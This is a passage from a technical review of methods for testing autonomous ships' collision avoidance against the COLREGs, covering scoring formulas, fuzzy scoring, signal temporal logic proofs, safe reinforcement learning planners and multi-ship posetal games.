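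Two angles, taken when the target first comes within detection range, determine the type of encounter. The relative bearing β is the direction of the target, measured clockwise from own ship's bow. The contact angle α is the direction of own ship, measured from the target's bow, positive to starboard and negative to port. In the crossing described earlier, where own ship steers north and the target steers west, β is 45 degrees and α is −45 degrees. The MIT program tests the conditions below in order, using default limits that the evaluator can change.

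| Encounter | Condition | Own ship's role |
|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | β between 112.5° and 247.5°, and own ship within 45° of the target's bow | Stand on |
| Overtaking | The same with the ships exchanged | Give way |
| Head-on | Each ship within 13° of the other's bow | Turn to starboard |
| Crossing, target to starboard | β between 0° and 112.5°, and α between −112.5° and 10° | Give way |
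| Crossing, target to port | The same with the ships exchanged | Stand on |

Only the 112.5-degree limit comes from the treaty. The 13-degree limit can change the score. If a target on a collision course lies 12 degrees off own ship's port bow, and own ship lies 12 degrees off the target's starboard bow, the encounter is head-on and both must turn. At 14 degrees it is a crossing, and own ship loses marks for turning. A cross-current makes the encounter harder to classify, because Rule 14 refers to the ships' headings, whereas radar measures their movement over the ground.

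### Marks for passing distance

To score safety, the evaluator chooses four distances: a collision distance, a near-miss distance, a minimum acceptable closest point of approach (CPA) and a preferred CPA. The score rises linearly between each distance and the next, from zero at the collision distance to 100 per cent at the preferred CPA. Woerner and colleagues give no default distances.

They also grade how the ships are pointing at the closest point, since crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing the same distance astern. For each of the two angles, written here as φ and taken as degrees from the bow on either side, the score is

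(1 − cos φ) / (1 − cos φ_c)

up to a cut-off φ_c, and 1 beyond it. The product of the two scores is the "pose" score.

In the crossing, a 60-degree turn after six minutes gave the same CPA, 1.41 miles, to starboard and to port. With a cut-off of 80 degrees for both angles, the starboard turn has a pose score of 0.90. The port turn scores only 0.04 because own ship is 15 degrees off the target's bow at the closest point. The effect on the combined score depends on how the evaluator combines pose with distance. Woerner and colleagues offer several methods, including the four below. The figures assume that 1.41 miles earns full marks for distance.

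| Method | Turn to starboard | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance × pose | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Pose as a bonus, total capped at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same manoeuvre can therefore score anything from 4 to 100 per cent for safety, depending on a choice the rules do not settle.

### Marks for the manoeuvre

A give-way vessel starts with full marks for compliance and loses some for acting late, for a change too small to notice, and for crossing ahead. The lateness factor is

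1 − D × (r_detect − r_manoeuvre) / r_detect

where r_detect is the distance at detection, r_manoeuvre the distance when the vessel acts, and D the largest deduction, which the evaluator sets. If own ship detects the target at the start of the crossing, 4.24 miles away, it has used up a third of the distance by the sixth minute and five sixths by the fifteenth. With D at 50 per cent, the early turn keeps 0.83 of its marks and the late turn 0.58. With D at 100 per cent, they keep 0.67 and 0.17.

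The formula measures delay from the point of actual detection, so a vessel with a poor look-out that first detected the target at 0.71 miles and turned at once would lose no points for delay. Woerner and colleagues use a fixed detection distance when the real one is unknown, and using it every time would penalize such late detection.

The deduction for the size of a turn is 50 per cent if the ship does not turn and falls steadily to zero at 30 degrees. A similar deduction for slowing down reaches zero when the ship has halved its speed. Because one clear change of course or speed is enough, the published procedure waives both deductions if either is below 30 per cent. But the turn deduction falls below 30 per cent at just over 12 degrees, so a ship at constant speed keeps 35 per cent of its marks if it turns 12 degrees and all of them if it turns 13. The same paper cites 30 degrees from common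 practice, and 35 from case law, as the smallest turn that is readily apparent. An evaluator could fix this by lowering the 30 per cent threshold for the waiver.

The contact angle at the closest point shows whether own ship crossed ahead. The suggested range for a penalty is −80 to 165 degrees. Both starboard turns in the example give −105 degrees, so own ship passed astern, while the port turn gives 15 degrees. In a head-on meeting, the program calculates ((sin φ − 1)/2)² for each of the two angles and multiplies the results. The product is 1 if each ship has the other exactly on its port beam and 0 if they pass starboard to starboard.

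A stand-on vessel loses marks for changing course or speed. By default, turns under 2 degrees incur no deduction, and the deduction for larger turns rises to a maximum of 50 percentage points at 30 degrees. A stand-on vessel that reversed course for no reason would keep half its marks, unless the evaluator set a higher maximum deduction. Slowing from 10 knots to 8 loses the vessel 10 points, but speeding up from 10 to 12 multiplies the score by (10/12)², a loss of 31 per cent.

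These deductions should not apply when the vessel turns for a bend in the channel or a third ship, or when it has to act because the other ship has not. Woerner and colleagues leave it to future work to model what a stand-on vessel would have done if the other ship had not been there. It is also hard to say when the duty to act begins. Heistand and Payne suggest testing whether the autonomous stand-on vessel could still avoid a collision by itself, but the test in Rule 17 is whether the *give-way* vessel could. When a nimble USV meets a slow tanker that should give way, the tanker may lose the ability to avoid a collision long before the USV does, so their test could start the duty too late.

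### The Norwegian revision and fuzzy scoring

Hagen's doctoral thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), *Topics on Marine Collision Avoidance* (2022), extended the MIT functions, and the method also appeared in an article, *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023). The method keeps separate scores for safety and for each rule, but defines the individual penalties in more detail. It also uses electronic charts to allow for shallow water, so a ship that could not turn further without running aground need not be scored as if it had been in the open sea. A stand-on ship is graded separately at different stages of the encounter, and regains points if it had to manoeuvre for a third vessel.

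In *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*, Tengesdal and Johansen demonstrate the method with a simulated encounter between four ships. Own ship had to give way to one ship in a crossing, turn for another it met head-on, and stand on for a third.

| Encounter | Main penalty or allowance | Score for the rule | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
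| Crossing, own ship gives way | Delay penalty of 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Head-on | Delay penalty of 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing, own ship stands on | Allowance of 0.20 for its other duties | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the give-way crossing, the rule score is one minus the delay penalty. The allowance in the last row partly solves the three-ship problem, in which a pairwise test failed a ship whatever it did. A ship can now turn for one vessel without losing all its marks for standing on to another. The size of the allowance is still a judgement, and the 2023 article presents its parameters and weights as its authors' own interpretation of the rules. Hagen also studied how crewed ships behave in normal traffic, hoping to find numerical values for terms such as "safe distance", but reports that this aim "could not be fully met".

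With fuzzy logic, the tester handles borderline cases by giving each turn a degree of membership in overlapping groups. A 25-degree turn might count as 0.7 "substantial" and 0.3 "small". Rules such as "if the turn is small and the distance is short, compliance is poor" then apply in proportion to these degrees, and the program blends their results into one score. The score has no sudden jump like the one at 12 degrees in the MIT procedure.

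*Verification of a collision avoidance algorithm in open sea and full visibility* (2021), a master's thesis at NTNU, uses fuzzy scoring to avoid adding sharp assumptions to the treaty. Trodahl, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) published the approach in a journal article, *Verification of collision avoidance algorithms in open sea and full visibility*. The thesis has one system that scores how well the ships cooperated and another that scores own ship alone, since classification societies are concerned only with the ship they are certifying. An encounter in which the target ship breaks the rules would score badly in the first system but would be a good test for the second. Fuzzy scoring still depends on assumptions, because somebody has to decide that a 25-degree turn is 0.7 substantial, and that figure is harder for an outsider to challenge than a plain limit.

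### The early and the late turn, scored

Heistand and Payne publish a complete formula, a weighted average of ten terms, so applying it to the crossing requires few invented values. The table compares the 60-degree starboard turn after six minutes with the same turn after fifteen. The comparison assumes that the destination is 10 miles north of the start and that own ship holds its new course until the target is 30 degrees behind its port beam, then heads straight for the destination. The two-mile standard for passing distance comes from Heistand and Payne's examples.

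| Term | Calculation | Weight | Early turn | Late turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of turn | Degrees ÷ 30, at most 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of speed change | Knots ÷ 5, at most 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Course changes (*n*) | cos(*n*/6) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Speed changes (*n*) | cos(*n*/6) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Course indecision | cos(2π × undecided time ÷ time to closest point) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
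| Speed indecision | Same formula | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance travelled | Straight-line distance ÷ actual distance | 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Time taken | Straight-line time ÷ actual time | 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Passing distance | CPA ÷ 2 miles | 3 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Crossing the bow | Distance ahead ÷ distance the target covers in 6 minutes, at most 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | Weighted average | 13 | **0.91** | **0.80** |

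Read literally, the formula gives a ship that keeps its speed zero for speed change, which would limit its total to 0.92. The table instead gives full marks for that term because Heistand and Payne award 0.99 to a ship that kept its speed.

The early turn rightly scores higher, but only by 0.11. The late turn left a gap of only 0.35 miles but gains marks for its shorter detour. In one of the published examples, a ship that changed course and speed several times before passing 1.89 miles clear scored 0.74. Mariners may dislike those repeated changes, but few would probably prefer the late turn.

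The formula also barely penalizes the turn to port. It counts the size of a turn but not its direction, and own ship crosses 1.46 miles ahead of the target, more than the one mile needed for full marks. The port turn can therefore score the same as the early starboard turn on everything except the detour. Even if the detour doubled the length of the passage, the port turn would score 0.85 in total, more than the late turn in the correct direction.

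### Who chooses the numbers

Heistand and Payne include an automatic fail, which sets the total to zero if the score for time, passing distance or bow crossing is zero. But a ship that passed 100 metres from the target after a last-moment turn would still score slightly above zero for distance, and about 0.77 in total. A minimum mark for each term would be a better safeguard. The indecision terms need a minimum mark too. As printed, their cosine falls to −1 for a ship undecided for half the time before the closest point, and rises back to 1 for a ship undecided throughout.

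Changing one threshold can affect the score more than changing the manoeuvre. If the standard for passing distance were half a mile, the figure that Hannaford and colleagues put to deck officers, the late turn would score 0.92, slightly more than the early turn scores under the two-mile standard. The schemes also differ. A ship that slows from 20 knots to 15 gets full marks for its speed change under Heistand and Payne's scheme, but that is only half the reduction that Woerner and colleagues treat as fully apparent.

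Both groups reply that the numbers are meant to be changed. Woerner and colleagues leave the pass mark and final settings to the certifying authority, which could adapt them to local waters, and their program can print the reason for each deduction. Heistand and Payne designed their total to show whether one version of a vessel's software is better than the previous one, and anyone who dislikes the weights can recompute it from the same tracks. This is a fair defence of using scores as a development tool. If the weights stay fixed, an engineer who sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 between versions knows where to look, even without knowing what 0.80 means on its own.

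Certification needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither the MIT work nor Hagen's thesis draws one. Pedersen and most of the co-authors work in research at DNV, a classification society. To draw that line, they use formal logic, in which a negative result means that the ship broke the requirement, although someone still has to choose the figures in the requirement.

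Reporting separate marks is probably the best way to avoid a misleading total. In the four-ship simulation, own ship scored zero for the head-on rule and full marks for safety. An average of 0.5 would make the manoeuvre look mediocre, although own ship failed to give way properly and still passed at a comfortable distance. The separate marks also need checking against the ships' tracks. Tengesdal and Johansen write that own ship came close to colliding with the vessel it was standing on for, but that encounter also has a safety score of 1.00.

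### When software learns the score

Tengesdal and Johansen want to use the scores to adjust collision-avoidance software automatically, and Woerner and colleagues also expect machine learning to use them. The software would then learn the formula's quirks along with the rules. Under the MIT lateness factor, a vessel scores best by turning as soon as it detects the target, however far away the target is. A planner tuned to that factor might alter course for a ship ten miles off, whose officer would see no reason for the turn. Porathe warned about this kind of confusion. A planner tuned to the published size deduction would gain nothing by turning more than 13 degrees, unless it needed a larger turn to keep its distance.

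Two developers could also tune their software differently and both obtain high scores. In simulations for *COLREG 2* (2023), a report from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, changing a few of an algorithm's input parameters changed its avoiding actions. An officer who had learned what to expect from one company's ships could then misjudge another's.

Compliance also competes with the software's other goals. Gonzalez and colleagues trained four simulated craft to rescue swimmers, then placed them among eight others that got in their way and raised the weight on COLREGs behaviour in steps of 10 per cent. With the best settings, the craft could rescue more swimmers only if they also had more near misses. A compliance score that includes time and distance, as Heistand and Payne's does, has the same trade-off built in. Reporting efficiency separately would be safer. The certifying authority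 could also withhold some of its encounters and settings from the developer, so that software tuned to one version of the score has to pass another.

### Do mariners agree with the scores?

There is very little evidence on whether these scores match independent judgement. The 2021 fuzzy-logic thesis compared its scores with a visual reading of track, heading and speed plots, which can catch gross errors but is not a check by an independent panel of navigators. The 2023 NTNU article tested its method on real and simulated encounters. It reports that the method identified the situations correctly and penalised undesired behaviour, but the article's authors had also decided which behaviour was undesired.

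In South Korea, Bae, Jung and Jang (2020) used experienced ship handlers and a full-mission bridge simulator to develop the evaluation model in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Collision-Avoidance Capability of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, so mariners helped shape the criteria. Testing whether the model's scores match professional judgement would require other mariners to grade new encounters without seeing the scores.

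Heistand and Payne propose adjusting their formula until its scores correlate with the grades that instructors give at the US Navy's Surface Warfare School Command. They would then use it to score a large number of certified human ship handlers in the school's simulators, and run the autonomous software through the same scenarios. A pass could then mean doing as well as a competent mariner, instead of reaching an arbitrary 0.8 or 0.9. They have not yet done this. A good correlation would not be enough, because the formula's scores could match instructors' grades on hundreds of ordinary crossings and still be as high as 0.85 for the occasional turn across another ship's bow. The instructors would also need to grade many rare and serious errors, and two instructors would need to grade some of the same runs to show how closely they agree.

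## Can the rules be written in formal logic, and what can then be proved?

An engineer can write each duty in formal logic as a statement that is either true or false of an encounter, instead of scoring the encounter. A computer can check the statement against recorded tracks, and in some cases the engineer can prove that a vessel's software will never violate it. Most recent work of this kind on the COLREGs uses signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, or a closely related language.

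### From a recorded track to a margin

The simplest STL statement is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance between the ships is at least 1 mile". A predicate can be true at some moments of an encounter and false at others. Engineers combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment, while "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. Both can be limited to a time window, as in "eventually, within 10 minutes, own ship has turned at least 30 degrees to starboard".

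Robustness is the margin by which a track meets or breaks a requirement. For a predicate, it is the measured value minus the threshold. For "always", it is the minimum over time, because one bad moment breaks the requirement. For "eventually", it is the maximum, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the ship met the requirement.

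In the crossing described earlier, two ships at 10 knots would collide after 18 minutes if neither turned. The table shows whether three of own ship's possible turns meet two requirements.

| Own ship's turn | Distance always at least 1 mile | At least 30° to starboard within 10 minutes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to starboard after 6 minutes | +0.41 miles | +30° | Met |
| 60° to starboard after 15 minutes | −0.65 miles | −30° | Broken |
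| 60° to port after 6 minutes | +0.41 miles | −30° | Broken |

The late turn scored 0.80 under Heistand and Payne's weighted average, but with a minimum, nothing else can offset the 0.65-mile shortfall. However, the minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a ship that is inside the limit for ten seconds can get the same score as one that stays there for ten minutes.

The margins also have different units, and "and" takes the smaller number. For the early turn that is 0.41, but only because one margin is 0.41 miles and the other is 30 degrees. Müller and colleagues divide each margin by the fastest rate at which the vessel can change that quantity. With their limits of 15 metres per second and 0.015 radians per second, 0.41 miles becomes 51 seconds and 30 degrees becomes 35 seconds, so the turn has the smaller margin. Pedersen and colleagues instead scale every margin to a range from −1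 to 1 and clip values outside it.

### Give-way duties as conditions

Most of the steering rules are conditional: if two ships are in a certain kind of encounter, one or both must act. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote the give-way duties in this form, and Müller and colleagues restated them as a single STL requirement with a robustness value. With the latter's time limits, it reads:

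**always** ( a give-way encounter begins and persists ⇒
 **eventually**, 60 to 135 seconds later, own ship has made a recognisable turn, **and**
 **eventually**, 60 to 210 seconds later, the ships are no longer on a collision course )

Two ships are on a collision course if they would pass within 1,800 metres of each other and are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within 420 seconds. An encounter exists when the target is on a collision course with own ship, lies in a certain sector around own ship, and points in a certain range of directions. The encounter persists if it would last 60 seconds with both ships holding course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff chose 60 seconds to represent the time an officer needs to decide that the encounter is not momentary. A recognisable turn is at least 20 degrees, to starboard in a crossing or head-on meeting and to either side when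 overtaking.

In the crossing, the ships meet that last condition at the eleventh minute, when they are 1.65 miles apart. Own ship must then turn by 13 minutes 15 seconds and be off the collision course by 14 minutes 30 seconds. The turn at the fifteenth minute misses both deadlines.

The turn at the sixth minute passes because own ship leaves the collision course before the encounter begins, so the "if" part is never true and there is nothing to check. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The turn to port at the sixth minute passes for the same reason, although it takes own ship across the target's bow.

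If there was no risk of collision at the sixth minute, the turn to port broke no rule. The treaty does not say when risk begins, and the 420-second horizon is an assumption about that. With a horizon of 18 minutes, the encounter would begin at the start of the example and the formula would reject the turn to port, but it would also reject the turn to starboard at the sixth minute for being nearly four minutes late.

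Vacuous passes, in which a ship complies only because the rule does not apply, can also inflate a compliance rate. Müller and colleagues ran a conventionally trained controller through 10,000 random encounters, and it complied in 95.7 per cent of them. The rule applied in only 21.0 per cent of the encounters, and the controller complied in 78.3 per cent of those. A developer who reports only the 95.7 per cent figure is mostly counting encounters in which the rule required nothing of the ship.

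### The stages of standing on

Pedersen and colleagues wrote STL formulas for Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17. Several of these judge distance using an imaginary region around each ship, which is longer at higher speeds. The formula for Rule 2 requires that two ships' regions never overlap. The formula for acting "in ample time" under Rule 8 does the same with regions about four times as long, and the formulas for overtaking and crossing reuse it. A good mark for Rule 2 therefore shows only that the ships stayed apart, which is a small part of what the rule requires. A turn to port across the target's bow can satisfy the formula for Rule 15 if it leaves enough room.

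Their formula for Rule 6 gives the highest safe speed as

top speed ÷ (1 + *a*(1 − visibility) + *b*(1 − traffic) + *c*(1 − distance to shore))

Each condition ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the tester chooses *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* is 1, zero visibility alone halves the permitted speed.

Rule 17, which gives the stand-on vessel successive duties, gets the most attention. Pedersen and colleagues mark the stages by the time left before a collision, using seven, five and two minutes as examples. The table applies these times to the crossing. The target is now the vessel under test because it is the stand-on vessel.

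| Time to collision | Stand-on vessel's duty | Distance in the crossing | Minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 7 minutes | Hold course and speed | Over 1.65 miles | Before 11 |
| 7 to 5 minutes | May manoeuvre | 1.65 to 1.18 miles | 11 to 13 |
| 5 to 2 minutes | Must manoeuvre | 1.18 to 0.47 miles | 13 to 16 |
| Less than 2 minutes | Should never let the other ship get this close | Under 0.47 miles | After 16 |

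If the give-way vessel waited until the fifteenth minute to turn, the stand-on vessel should have acted two minutes earlier. Time thresholds alone work badly when one ship slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 1 knot, the ships close only 216 metres in seven minutes, so Pedersen and colleagues add minimum distances based on the size of the other ship's region.

The final formula uses only the seven-minute and two-minute limits. Outside seven minutes, the stand-on vessel may make only small changes of course and speed, and the other ship must never come within two minutes. A stand-on vessel that does nothing at five minutes can still satisfy the formula if the other ship turns late but stays outside the two-minute limit. A separate formula covers Rule 17's warning against turning to port for a ship on the port side.

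Pedersen and colleagues tried the formulas on a simulated encounter in which own ship had to turn for a ship it met head-on while standing on for another crossing from port. Neither of the other ships manoeuvred. In one run own ship turned to starboard, and in another it first made a full circle.

| Requirement | Starboard turn | Full circle, then starboard turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 14, towards the head-on ship | 0.86 | 0.80 |
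| Rule 8, towards the head-on ship | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2, towards the crossing ship | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rule 8, towards the crossing ship | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| Rule 17, towards the crossing ship | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The full circle satisfies every formula and receives the maximum score for standing on. The stand-on formula can allow this because it stops restricting the vessel once the other ship is within seven minutes. But a stand-on vessel is meant to be predictable, and an officer on either of the other ships might find a full circle hard to interpret. The circle also passes Rule 8 by a margin of 0.01, so a slightly larger region would have made it fail.

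### Restricting a planner to compliant moves

An engineer can use these formulas to assess a voyage afterwards, or build them into the vessel so that it cannot choose a move that breaks them. Krasowski and Althoff built them into a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Such a planner can normally try any move during training, and its behaviour afterwards is not guaranteed. Theirs can choose only from moves that another program has already checked.

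The list depends on a statechart, which is a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them.

| Mode | When it applies | Moves the planner may choose |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | No encounter rule applies | Any of 49 combinations of acceleration and turning rate |
| Stand-on | The target must give way | Hold course and speed |
| Head-on or crossing | Own ship must give way | Verified turns to starboard |
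| Overtaking | Own ship must give way | Verified turns to the side that suits the target's heading |
| Emergency | The target could reach own ship's path within 3 minutes | The emergency controller's move |

To verify a turn, the program simulates own ship in steps of 40 seconds, up to 200 seconds ahead, and assumes that the target holds its course and speed. The heading must change by at least 20 degrees in the first step. If that does not resolve the encounter, the program tries continuing the turn, or holding or increasing speed after it. It accepts a manoeuvre only if own ship never enters the safety margin around the target and the two ships are no longer on a collision course at the end.

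For emergencies, the program no longer assumes that the target will follow the rules. It computes every position the target could reach by accelerating in any direction at up to 0.045 metres per second squared. Over three minutes, that could put the target up to about 730 metres from where it would otherwise have been. If any of those positions overlaps own ship's path, the emergency controller takes over. It usually steers behind the target's stern, but it turns 90 degrees if the target is coming from nearly ahead, and speeds up if the target is almost astern and speeding up is enough to avoid a collision.

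Krasowski and Althoff then prove two theorems. They first show that no two encounter types can apply at once, because each needs the target to have a different position or heading. The statechart therefore always switches to the mode that the formal rules require. Since the planner can choose only moves that comply in the current mode, its whole track complies.

Krasowski and Althoff tested the planner in simulation with a 175-metre container ship and one other vessel. They built 2,000 critical encounters, kept 600 for testing, and added 49 from a month of AIS records off the United States. One baseline planner learned only to reach its goal and avoid collisions, and another also received a penalty for behaviour that did not fit the COLREGs. They trained each type ten times. The table gives averages for the 600 constructed encounters.

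| Planner | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Time in emergency mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Baseline with COLREGs penalty | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline, moves restricted after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| COLREGs penalty, moves restricted after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Moves restricted during and after training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

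The penalty barely helped, which is a good reason not to rely on rewards alone to teach the rules. Restricting the moves only after training roughly halved the success rate, probably because the restrictions led the planner into situations that were rare in its training. On the recorded encounters, which were easier, restricting the two baselines in this way lowered their success rates by 5 percentage points or less. The planner trained with restrictions reached its goal in 78.2 per cent of the recorded encounters, again without a collision or violation.

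The experiment was bound to find no rule violations, because it counted violations of the same formal rules that had restricted the moves. The absence of collisions is more informative, because neither theorem rules collisions out. Krasowski and Althoff could not formalise the duty to minimise risk in an emergency, because the treaty does not specify how to minimise it, so they could not verify the emergency controller. That controller was in charge for 6 per cent of the time, including the most dangerous moments. The target vessels in the constructed encounters held nearly steady courses, so the tests did not include a ship that suddenly turned the wrong way.

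The proof also does not establish that a compliant move always exists. It establishes that every move on the list complies, which would be true even if the list were empty. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the time limits by hand so that the planner would have enough time to give way, and they leave for future research a proof that this always works.

Pedersen and colleagues raise a legal objection. Standing on has the lowest priority in the statechart, so own ship starts to give way if the other vessel's movement turns the encounter into one where own ship has that duty. If a faster ship comes up from behind on the starboard side and then angles across own ship's bow, the formulas could reclassify it as a crossing vessel and make own ship give way, although under Rule 13 it is still overtaking. Own ship could therefore breach the COLREGs while complying with the formal rules, and both theorems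 would still be correct.

Simple slips can have the same effect. In the published definition of when an emergency is over, the text requires the ships to be more than a minimum distance apart, but the formula requires them to be at or within that distance. The software may well use the correct condition. A proof checker would accept either version, so someone who knows the rules also has to read the formulas.

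### When the other ship's path is uncertain

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, dropped the assumption that the target's future path is known exactly. For each future moment they compute a set of positions, headings and speeds the target is likely to have, then find the lowest and highest robustness within that set. If the robustness of "a head-on encounter is developing" ranges from −1.0 to 2.4, there may or may not be an encounter. Their monitor starts an avoiding turn as soon as the highest robustness is above zero, which closely matches Rule 7's instruction to assume that risk exists if in doubt.

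The researchers built the sets from physical and simulated runs. About 100 runs of a model ship in a laboratory pool gave the range of disturbances from water and waves, and thousands of simulated runs used disturbances within that range. The researchers then steered a one-metre model tug towards a 2.6-metre model drillship, with and without waves about 3 centimetres high. One comparison monitor used ordinary STL with a single predicted path, and another used TCPA and the target's relative position.

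| Monitor | Encounters | Collisions | Head-on encounters detected in waves | Crossings detected in waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL with one predicted path | 40 | 5 | 75% | 100% |
| TCPA and position | 40 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| STL with a set of paths | 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The collision counts are calculated from the published rates. Using sets clearly improved on ordinary STL, which detected head-on encounters several seconds late or missed them. Compared with the much simpler TCPA monitor, it resulted in only one fewer collision in 40 encounters, which could be due to chance, although the TCPA monitor's trigger times were also less consistent.

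The guarantee is statistical. If conditions at sea match those in the calibration runs, then with very high confidence each set of predicted paths contains at least 95.5 per cent of the paths the target could take. In 2 of the 60 trials with waves, Dietrich and colleagues measured disturbances outside the assumed range. A full-size ship in changing weather would probably exceed its calibrated range more often, and its target might be a vessel that nobody had calibrated.

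### Ranking duties when several ships meet

Krasowski and Althoff limited their proof to two ships because the duties in the COLREGs can conflict when more ships are involved, as in the earlier three-ship example. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which duty a ship may break.

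Lercher and colleagues give each ship three measures for every other ship nearby, one each for avoiding collision, giving way and standing on. A measure is zero if the ship complies and negative if it does not, so a ship gains nothing by complying more than it has to. Avoiding collisions ranks above the other two, in line with Rule 2. The treaty does not say whether giving way matters more than standing on, so they leave those two unranked. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partially ordered set, or poset, which gives posetal games their name.

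One outcome is at least as good as another for a ship if, wherever it does worse on some measure, it does better on a more important one. A plan that avoids a collision by breaking the stand-on duty is therefore better than a plan that keeps the duty but leads to a collision. If two plans both avoid a collision, but one breaks the stand-on duty and the other breaks the give-way duty, neither is better. If the duties were weighted instead, a large enough gain on one could always offset a loss on the other.

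The ships then look for an equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no ship can do better by changing only its own plan. Lercher and colleagues call a combination legal if it is an equilibrium under the legal ranking. Each owner may add private aims, such as a short route, below the legal measures, and may rank duties that the law leaves unranked. The main theorem is that these additions can remove equilibria but never create them, so no private aim can make an illegal combination stable. The three-ship case had 102 legal equilibria. Adding route and goal preferences left 17, and having one ship put giving way first and another put standing on first left 6.

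Lercher and colleagues tested the method on seven encounters with two to four ships, and none ended in a collision. The two-ship encounters had no violations. In the three-ship encounter, all the ships turned to starboard, as in the roundabout solution described earlier, and each broke its duty to stand on. A four-ship encounter with a sailing boat and a fishing vessel had five violations, including a failure to give way to the fishing vessel.

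An audit labels a violation "forced" if the ship could not have come closer to complying without doing worse on a duty of higher or unranked priority. All of the violations were forced, but this follows from the definition of an equilibrium, because a ship that could have done better in this way would have changed its plan. The audit is still useful because it identifies the conflicting duty, which a pairwise oracle cannot do. But it changes only one ship's plan at a time, so it does not rule out that two ships could both have complied by changing their plans together. Under the *Ever Smart* judgment, some of these turns might not count as violations.

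The same test can pick out a ship that ignores the law. Lercher and colleagues made one ship at a time head straight for its goal at full speed, and the test identified that ship in three of four cases. In the fourth, the ship had to stand on (keep its course and speed) for both of the others, so going straight was lawful.

A regulator could refine the ranking in the same way as an owner. When Lercher and colleagues added Rule 18's order of vessel types to a three-ship encounter with a fishing vessel, the number of legal equilibria fell from 92 to 50. If a new priority contradicts an old one, the method detects the loop in the ranking. The theorem covers only changes that leave all existing prohibitions in place, so it might not cover a judgment that replaces one duty with another, as the Supreme Court's did in the *Ever Smart* case.

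Using the method at sea would be much harder than proving theorems about it. Each ship commits to a complete plan before the encounter begins, chosen from a finite list, and four ships can have more than 160,000 combinations of plans. The ships must also exchange plans. In one protocol, each ship broadcasts every equilibrium it finds, and all choose the best one that everyone has proposed. This took 271 messages in the hardest four-ship case. In another, the ships pass around a single set of plans and each improves its own part. This took about 17 messages, but a single run could end in a much worse equilibrium. Neither protocol works if one of the vessels, such as a fishing boat, has no data link.

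### What each guarantee assumes

| | Krasowski and Althoff | Dietrich and colleagues | Lercher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every move outside an emergency complies with the formulas | The true margin lies within the computed range with a stated probability | Private aims never make an illegal combination of plans stable |
| Perception | No error in the target's position, heading or speed | Near-perfect tracking by cameras in the pool | Every ship knows which legal duties apply to all the others |
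| Own ship | Turns and accelerates exactly as commanded | Holds course and speed over the prediction period | Follows its chosen plan exactly |
| Waters | Open sea, with no traffic lanes or obstacles | Open water, with waves like those in calibration | Open sea in good visibility |
| Other ships | One power-driven vessel, which holds its course while own ship gives way | One vessel, which moves as in calibration | All put the legal ranking first and follow the protocol |

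Real traffic can easily break these assumptions. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency check assumes that the target never exceeds 10 metres per second (19.4 knots), but the ferry *Stena Carisma* travelled at more than 30 knots. Raising the limit would enlarge the set of positions that the target might reach, and the ship would spend more time in the mode that nobody can verify.

Better sensors and ship models would make the assumptions more realistic, but they would not show that a formula means the same as the rule. Suppose a target on a collision course lies 6 degrees off own ship's port bow and moves twice as fast. Krasowski and Althoff count a target as head-on only within 5 degrees of the bow, so own ship must hold its course. Dietrich and colleagues use 10 degrees, so own ship must turn to starboard. An engineer could prove that two vessels comply, each with a different definition, and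 they would act differently in this encounter. Rule 14's instruction for cases of doubt favours the wider sector here but does not set its width. Pedersen and colleagues plan to adjust such figures using AIS records, interviews with experienced navigators and studies of past accidents.

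## How are test encounters chosen, and how many are enough?

An oracle judges one encounter at a time, so a vessel's overall result depends on which encounters the tester runs. Sea trials can cover only a few. A simulator can run thousands, including ones too dangerous to stage with real ships, but it cannot run every possible encounter.

### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose a tester describes each target ship by its bearing from own ship (24 values, one every 15 degrees), its speed (5 values) and the time until the ships would meet (4 values). This gives each target 480 possible settings. Three levels of visibility triple the total. The table assumes that no two targets share a setting and that each simulation takes one second.

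| Target ships | Combinations | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 344,880 | 4 days |
| 3 | 54,950,880 | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 6,552,892,440 | 208 years |

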